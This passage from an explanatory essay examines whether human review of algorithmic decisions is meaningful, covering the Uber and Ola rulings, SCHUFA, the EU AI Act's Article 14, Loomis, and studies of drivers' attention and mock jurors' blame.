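The last gap comes from WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. In *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that brought the cases, quotes the court's conclusion that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

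Uber's defence is also hard to reconcile with its privacy statement, in which it told users that it made automated decisions when it deactivated people for fraud. The messages to the three drivers contained no details of what they had supposedly done, although a reviewer who had studied a driver's case could presumably have named the rides in question.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. The drivers did not dispute that the interview took place, and the court considered it enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview is imperfect evidence of such intervention, since an employee can listen to the driver and still follow the software. But it can give the employee information that the software lacks, such as a driver's explanation that the cancelled rides were all at an airport where the app kept showing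 the wrong terminal.

Uber lost because it could not show that its reviewers did more than approve everything without looking, and the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. The ruling does not establish that this was all the reviewers did. James Farrar, the director of Worker Info Exchange, went further than the court when he described such systems as having "no humans in the loop". Fountain Court (2023), a note by a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, is closer to the ruling in describing humans who were "supposed to have reviewed" the algorithm's decisions.

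A company with careful reviewers but no records could lose in the same way. Useful records would include how often reviewers disagreed with the software. If they cleared 80 of 1,000 flagged drivers, for example, they plainly had some influence. Reviewers might clear none because the software was very accurate, but the company would then need another way to prove that they had examined the cases.

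### Ola, and the driver who got no explanation

The court issued three linked judgments that day. In the other two, drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola sought information about how the companies' systems worked. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions, so these cases also depended on whether a human had taken part in the decisions.

The Ola drivers asked about the company's "fraud probability score", its earnings profiles and how it allocated journeys. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, the judges held Ola to the same standard, that human monitoring must be meaningful and more than a token act. They ordered Ola to disclose how it used the scores and profiles. Uber also had to explain its pricing. Although a single fare is a small matter, the court reasoned that a series of automated fares determines what a driver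 can earn.

Both companies argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court thought withholding everything was disproportionate. According to Metikoš's *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time", 2023), the court required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and, at an aggregate level, the weight of each. Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

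The driver whom Uber had interviewed did not get this information, because a human had taken part in that decision. Metikoš criticises this result because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. The Austrian data protection authority took a broader view in 2020 and granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch ruling, a company that hires genuine reviewers oddly owes people less information about its software, although a driver who has had a proper interview should at least know the accusation.

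The CJEU has since said that an explanation of an automated decision must let the person affected understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

At Uber, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company. Lending often involves two companies, one that calculates a credit score and another that decides whether to lend. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

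A woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind this. It told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it did not have to explain the decision because it had not made one. The German court handling her case saw that this would leave a gap, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and so could not explain it.

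On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if clients such as banks give the score "a determining role" in granting credit, according to the court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The law firm Michalsons quotes the ruling's formal wording, under which the client must draw "strongly" on the score. A refusal can therefore still count as an automated decision even if a bank employee signs it. The court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had thought that the lender's part in such a case had a "purely formal character".

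It is hard to tell how heavily a bank can rely on a credit score before the score itself counts as a decision. Suppose one bank refuses everyone below a certain score, while another considers the score along with payslips and an interview. The same SCHUFA score would be a decision at the first bank and probably not at the second. Whether SCHUFA's scoring falls under Article 22 therefore depends on what its clients do, and SCHUFA may not be able to observe that. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, so the ruling did not ban credit scoring.

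An Italian court had already demanded more of public authorities. In 2016 an algorithm sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts, some of them far from home. Biber reports that the Administrative Court of Lazio held in 2019 that software may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role" in such decisions, however accurate it becomes. Under that approach, an authority could not use statistics on the algorithm's accuracy to justify a decision if no official had looked at the case.

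### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers. CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, and blocked others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

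PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber called the fine disproportionate, said its policies include human reviews, and planned to appeal.

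Uber's statement and the regulator's finding may both be true, because they may concern different stages. In the Amsterdam case, Uber's staff reviewed fraud cases before the final closure of an account. The regulator was concerned with the earlier temporary block and with low ratings. A driver earns nothing through the app during a temporary block, even if a reviewer lifts it a week later. Uber could argue that it has to stop suspected fraud quickly. Article 22's contract exception might cover some urgent blocks, but Uber would then have to offer drivers human intervention and a way to contest the decision.

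The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, leaves less room for argument. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. The staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection helps reviewers who have the formal power to override a system but may fear using it, a practical problem that Article 22 doesn't mention.

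Australian drivers have had a more direct remedy since 2024, when the country's workplace tribunal gained the power to consider whether a platform deactivated a worker unfairly. *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes a case in which Uber Eats staff focused on a delivery rider's automated customer rating, which had fallen below 85%, and did not consider his view. The tribunal ordered the company to reactivate him. It did not need to find that software alone had made the decision, because decisions made by people can also be ruled unfair.

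### The British test and the regulators' guidance

Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

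The Act is also more permissive than the EU rule because it generally lets organisations make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. A company that shows meaningful human involvement avoids these duties, so it has much the same reason to add a reviewer as it would in the EU.

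*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines how hard it is to apply the British test to a system that warns the reviewer only about uncertain predictions. A warning may make the reviewer stop and think, but without one the reviewer may simply approve the result. The same person could therefore be meaningfully involved in the flagged decisions and barely involved in the rest, even though confident predictions can also be wrong.

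The paper recommends logging how uncertain the model was, whether a warning appeared, and whether and why the reviewer agreed with the model. Such a log would supply much of the evidence that Uber could not produce in Amsterdam. It would also record every hasty approval, which might help prove a case against the company.

The EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines on Article 22 in 2018, which require a reviewer who is authorised and competent to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In March 2025, the Dutch authority opened a consultation on more detailed guidance. PPC Land reports that the draft adds that reviewers must use their authority when a case warrants it. The addition is sensible, because Uber's two reviewers could presumably have cleared a driver, but the Amsterdam judges still wanted to know how the reviewers had influenced the result.

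In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the design of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring, the management of workers and policing. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

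The provider must supply a system that lets the person overseeing it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples involve a recruiter using software that ranks job applicants.

| What the person must be able to do | What this might mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot faults | Knows that the software reads scanned CVs badly |
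| Stay aware of automation bias | Knows that people tend to accept a ranking without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that a score of 70 does not mean a 70% chance of success |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Can interview someone the software ranked last |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Can halt the screening if it starts rejecting everyone from one town |

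Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. It is close to automation complacency, in which a supervisor stops watching, but a biased reviewer may read a recommendation closely and still give it too much weight.

Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If a bank buys a well-designed credit system but assigns an untrained temporary worker to approve 400 applications in a morning, the bank has probably breached Article 26, even if the provider has complied with Article 14.

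This division can let the provider and deployer blame each other. A provider can tell users about automation bias, but it does not control their workload. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls the requirements on automation bias unclear and argues that a company that meets them may still have made a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, especially after *SCHUFA*. A trained and well-informed employee who nearly always follows the score could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules even though the score effectively determines the outcome. The paper suggests that provider and deployer may share responsibility under data protection law as well.

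*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts a person who approves each decision with one who monitors a running system and can intervene. The paper argues that effective monitoring under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the approval that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require, since an approver may only rubber-stamp the results. This is a persuasive reading of Article 22's wording, but the Amsterdam judges and the CJEU both looked beyond whether a human was present, so the two laws are closer in practice than their texts suggest. Article 14 also has a weakness, because people do not always oversee a system effectively even when they can.

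The AI Act also covers fewer systems than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to any automated processing, whether or not it counts as AI. The Act is not meant to apply to software that only carries out rules written by people. Uber's ERAF reportedly worked from dozens of rules, so it might fall outside the Act if people wrote all of them.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, Article 14 also bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the legislature considers it disproportionate. Those areas include many of the uses where a false match does the most harm.

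The word "separately" matters. If each checker misses one false match in five, both will miss it in 1/5 × 1/5 = 4% of cases when they work independently, but in 20% of cases when the second just copies the first. Uber also required two employees to agree, but a court would need to know whether each had reviewed the evidence independently.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed waiting until technical standards were ready, with a final deadline of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Standards matter because Article 14 doesn't specify how many cases a person can review in an hour or how often reviewers should disagree with the software. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply.

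### Loomis: written cautions for judges

In 2016, an American court tried a warning similar to telling reviewers to beware of automation bias. Wisconsin prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included high-risk scores for Loomis from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

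In *State v. Loomis*, the defendant argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because its method was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence but required future reports with COMPAS scores to carry written cautions for the judge. These must state that the maker keeps the method secret, that the scores come from data about groups, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool overstates the risk posed by minority offenders. They must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers had not designed it for sentencing.

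A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* the following year doubted that these cautions would make judges much more sceptical. The cautions don't indicate how serious each problem is, so a judge cannot tell whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. Judges also have little ability to evaluate such tools, and may feel pressure to use them. Every report also carries the same text, so a judge who has read it fifty times may give it no more attention than a trader gives a familiar pop-up.

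The court also imposed a requirement that seems more useful. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. An appeal court can check those reasons, but not whether a judge heeded a caution. Even so, a judge who has seen a high score can usually find other reasons for a severe sentence. Loomis's judge later said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but neither Loomis nor the appeal court could test it.

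### Approving an AI agent's actions

Some AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, ask a person to approve each action first. Article 22 has no exemption for them. An agent that tidies a spreadsheet makes no significant decision about anyone, but if an agent rejects job applicants and a recruiter clicks "approve" each time, the employer faces the same question as Uber. On the Amsterdam court's reasoning, the employer would have to show what the recruiter looked at, what the recruiter knew about the applicants and how the recruiter influenced the outcome.

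A person who approves actions one by one can also miss their combined effect. Most of the orders in Citigroup's mistaken basket were within the limit on individual orders, although together they came to $196 billion. Similarly, a recruiter might approve an agent's narrower job advert, then a stricter filter, then a batch of rejections, each of which looks reasonable on its own, without noticing that the combination excludes almost everyone over fifty. To catch that, the recruiter needs to see the overall result before the agent sends the rejections, because stopping the agent afterwards would not recall the emails.

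## Experiments on attention, reminders and blame

A court that faults a driver, a trader or a recruiter for poor supervision assumes that the person could have supervised the system properly once told to. Many people also expect whoever could best have prevented the harm to bear most of the blame. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly with drivers and more recently with mock jurors who judge doctors.

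### How drivers adapt to reminders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, ran two road studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each lasting a month. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. After an hour and a half of training, they each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 while cameras recorded their hands and eyes.

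Autopilot still monitored the driver's attention through the steering wheel, as it had in McGee's car. A reminder began with a silent message and a flashing light on the central screen, which could last 15 seconds. If the driver didn't respond, the car sounded a tone, then more tones, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Only 72 of the reminders went beyond the silent stage.

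| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers had learned the timing of the reminders. They let more of them start but stopped them before they escalated, usually by nudging the wheel and in 126 cases with a knee or another part of the body. In the seconds around a silent reminder, the share of time they had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. They put a hand back about as quickly as before, in just under three seconds, but took it away about a second sooner after the reminder ended.

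The silent reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before it appeared, 56% while it was showing, and 74% in the ten seconds afterwards. They spent most of the lost time looking at the screen. In about half the cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder started, so it also interrupted drivers who were following the instructions.

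Lockouts seem to have worked better, although the evidence comes mainly from one driver, who accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Ten drivers were never locked out. The driver with 12 was locked out more often in a month than McGee, who averaged about eight, which makes it harder to call McGee an exception. The steady fall in lockouts is also better evidence that they change behaviour than the conversations with Tesla owners that Alan Moore relied on in *Benavides*. But Moore proposed a week's suspension, which Mueller and colleagues did not test.

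The researchers did not measure crashes or compare Autopilot with manual driving. They lacked usable video of drivers' eyes for about a third of the silent reminders, and they analysed only the seconds around each reminder. It is therefore unclear whether many short lapses were safer than fewer long ones.

### Distraction in the Volvo study

In the other road study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), researchers lent 29 drivers in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required hands on the wheel. Volvo changed the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. They measured how often drivers on the motorway used a phone, ate, groomed themselves or did something else that occupied their eyes and hands.

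| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B, after one update | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C, after both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the last two weeks, all three groups were more distracted with it, but the difference in overall distraction was statistically significant only for group B. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) oversimplifies these results as more distraction with Pilot Assist in all three groups.

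Group B's result also comes from only 0.6 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, the total for its ten members in the last two weeks, so the 24.7% represents about nine minutes of distraction. Group C supplied far more data, but its members did more motorway driving and had training that emphasised the system's benefits. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, perhaps on stretches where they already felt safe enough to do something else.

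An earlier report, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that drivers became more than twice as likely to appear disengaged over a month with Pilot Assist. Its ten drivers were the people in group A, so it doesn't provide separate confirmation.

The studies support the claim that some drivers become complacent within weeks, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is or how many drivers it affects.

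### Rating the safeguards

In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 Level 2 systems. It rated Lexus's Teammate acceptable, two other systems marginal and the remaining 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

For full marks on reminders, a system had to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual message, within 10 seconds of the driver looking away or being unready to steer. Before 20 seconds had passed, it had to add a third kind or start slowing the car. A separate test required the system to start slowing the car within 35 seconds, call for help, and prevent the driver from using the system again during that drive. These limits are looser than those in UN Regulation 171, which requires a car to begin stopping within 18 seconds if the driver keeps looking away.

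Ford's BlueCruise ratings depended heavily on what was tested. IIHS rated its reminders good and its driver monitoring acceptable, the highest monitoring score any system received, but rated it poor overall. One of its weakest scores was for letting people drive with other safety features off. The driver in the reminder test deliberately kept looking away, so BlueCruise could do well even though a 0.2-second glance at the road could reset its timer.

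A claimant could use the ratings to show that a safer design was feasible, since at least one system did well in each category. But the ratings apply only to the models and software that IIHS tested. The Tesla software it tested, for instance, predated the December 2023 recall.

The ratings also reward cars that let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. NHTSA criticised Autopilot for discouraging such corrections. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars that allow them were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Survey answers are weaker evidence than video of people driving, and cautious drivers may also choose different cars from other drivers.

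### Attention and readiness to act

A car can check whether a driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking, but a driver who passes both checks may still be unprepared to take over. Simulator experiments come closer to measuring readiness because researchers can create a hazard and record what the driver does.

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had each participant take over from a semi-automated car in several situations. The hazard was either a moving pedestrian or a crash scene ahead, and the driver had no other task, held a conversation or did a working-memory exercise. The researchers recorded steering, braking, heart rate, skin response, brain activity and the driver's own rating of the workload.

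The type of hazard affected takeovers more than the extra tasks did. Drivers took longer to deal with pedestrians and varied more in how they did so, while the extra tasks had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. The researchers had expected the extra tasks to make takeovers slower or less stable, especially with a pedestrian.

That is mildly encouraging for drivers who talk to a passenger, but it is little evidence about someone like McGee, who was reaching for a phone on the floor, because conversation and memory tasks leave the eyes free to watch the road. A longer manoeuvre is also not necessarily worse, since a driver may need to wait and see which way a pedestrian will walk.

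Time pressure had a clearer effect on the choices drivers made. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people in China how much they would gain or lose from decisions such as braking when a car advised it. They then ran two driving simulations with 54 participants each, in which the car suggested a route, an overtaking manoeuvre or a way to avoid a collision.

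The researchers scored each choice by weighing its value if the car's advice was right against its value if the advice was wrong. Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time, and a driver values necessary braking at 10 points and needless braking at −2. Following advice to brake is then worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6 points

With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, participants came close to the best available score. With less time, they tended to make a simple, cautious choice, such as avoiding a collision whatever the car advised. A court might well think that choice reasonable even if it scored badly.

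The experiment does not show that 3.5 seconds is enough warning for every takeover, because participants chose between options the car had presented, and the score reflects their own values rather than whether they would have avoided a crash. A driver who has been watching a film must first work out what is happening on the road. Zhang and colleagues also tried voice alerts that became more urgent as decisions got worse, which seemed to help, but only eight people took part.

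None of these experiments shows that a reminder that gets a driver's hands back on the wheel or eyes back on the road also restores the ability to act. The Tesla study gives reason to doubt it, because its drivers met the sensor's requirements while spending more time on other things. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the reminders and then test the same drivers with an unexpected hazard, which would be dangerous on a public road.

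### Who gets the blame when both fail

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of how people divide blame between a driver and a car. Participants read short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, controlled the car, and a second was responsible for correcting mistakes. Participants scored each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and, in most of the studies, for causing the death.

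When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people put most of the blame on the one that made it. In the first study, a driver who wrongly swerved into the pedestrian was rated about 64 points higher on blame than one who had kept the car on a safe course.

The results changed when both drivers made a mistake, the main driver by failing to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver by failing to step in. The human then scored higher in all five studies.

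| Study | Participants compared | Material | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Cars with two drivers, human or machine | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Cars shared by a human and a machine | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one person and five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Stories presented as newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same, with a sample representative of the US population | 2.6 |

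The machine got less blame when it shared the car with a human. In the second study, its blame score was 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when a human was supposed to be supervising it. This fits the "moral crumple zone" argument that a human operator can absorb blame that would otherwise fall on the technology.

The effect was small in the large representative sample, which most resembles a pool of jurors. Participants gave the human only 2.6 points more, with both scores in the high sixties. These scores aren't shares of fault, since a participant could give both drivers 100.

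Awad and Levine nevertheless expected juries to treat manufacturers too leniently in such cases, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed. The *Benavides* jury, however, put 33% of the fault on Tesla and added $200 million in punitive damages. One verdict cannot refute a claim about juries in general, but those jurors had heard about Tesla's marketing, its data and McGee's 23 strikeouts, which would not fit in the short stories used in experiments.

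The stories also leave out a large part of the crumple zone argument, which concerns operators who had little real control. A later online experiment with 250 people addressed this more directly. Each participant read about a partially automated car that suddenly prompted its driver to take over, but the driver failed to do so and crashed. Some drivers had been paying attention, some had been using the entertainment system, and others had let their minds wander.

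Participants recognised that the distracted drivers were less able to take over, but did not blame them less or shift blame to the car or its maker. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to use the screen. Many argued that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have expected it to fail.

This finding better supports the crumple zone claim, because participants did not blame drivers less when the drivers had less control. But participants may have reasoned that distracted drivers were responsible for losing control, which is also how a court would treat someone who picked up a phone. That reasoning is harder to defend when a driver's mind wandered, since long stretches of uneventful monitoring encourage mind-wandering. Participants were not told about the research on this effect, so it is unknown whether hearing about it from an expert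 witness would have changed their answers.

### Radiologists who disagree with an AI system

In the car experiments, the machine had failed too. A radiologist who judges a scan normal after an AI system correctly flags an abnormality faces a different problem.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality that led to delayed treatment and death. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and the jurors either were or were not told how often it was wrong.

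Mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Telling jurors the AI's error rates reduced this effect.

Error rates matter because jurors know in hindsight that the AI was right. If half the scans a system flags are normal, a flag is as likely to be wrong as right before the radiologist considers any other evidence, so rejecting it looks less careless. Carmakers similarly argue that a hazard detection that later proved correct was, at the time, one of many that might have been false.

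The same research team published a follow-up in 2026 on the order in which a radiologist works. In the hypothetical case, the AI flagged an abnormality but the radiologist judged the scan normal. When the radiologist had read the scan twice, the proportion of mock jurors who found fault fell to 53%, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. A second reading takes time, which undermines one of the main reasons for using the software. It's unknown whether reading twice would also help when the AI misses the abnormality, according to AJMC (2026), a medical journal's news site.

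Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks these attitudes give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI, since a mistaken disagreement will count against them. That would defeat much of the purpose of having a human check the result. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show that its reviewers had influenced the software's decisions, but a radiologist who influences the decision may be more likely to be sued successfully.

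Earlier work on treatment supports the same conclusion. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each member of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. The advice was for either standard or unusual care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, read the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are harder on doctors who reject the advice, although some legal scholars had predicted that following unusual advice would increase a doctor's liability. Tacconelli and colleagues' own trial extended the question to countries where court-appointed experts, rather than jurors, determine liability.

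The medical results complicate the crumple zone argument. People can be blamed less when a machine's output matches their decision, and more when it differs and turns out to be right. The manufacturer was not on trial in these stories, so the results do not show whether blame moved from the company to the doctor.

### What the findings can prove in court

Research on groups of drivers is most useful against a manufacturer that says it could not have foreseen inattention. If a few ordinary volunteers soon learn to silence reminders with a knee, a company with data from thousands of cars should know about it. But findings published in 2024 cannot show what Tesla knew when it built McGee's car.

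The same research is much less useful for proving what caused one crash. Suppose a better reminder would prevent 40% of drivers' long lapses. It could save many lives, but a claimant could not rely on that figure alone to show that the reminder would more likely than not have prevented this driver's lapse. A figure of 70% would help the claimant more, provided the driver resembled the people in the study. An average would describe the 14 Tesla drivers badly, since ten had no lockouts and one had twelve. The log of the driver's own alerts and responses is usually better evidence.

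A high rate of distraction does not excuse a supervisor, because a common lapse can still be negligent. In a criminal case, however, evidence that many trained people lapse in the same conditions might help a defendant such as Rafaela Vasquez argue that the lapse was not a "gross deviation" from reasonable care.

Lawyers can use studies of mock jurors to decide whether to settle or which facts to emphasise, but not to show that a real jury would reach the same result. Real jurors hear witnesses on both sides, receive legal instructions and have to persuade one another. The radiology experiments give a defence lawyer a reason to ask the judge to admit the AI system's error rates, because without them the jury may know only about the one scan on which the software was right.
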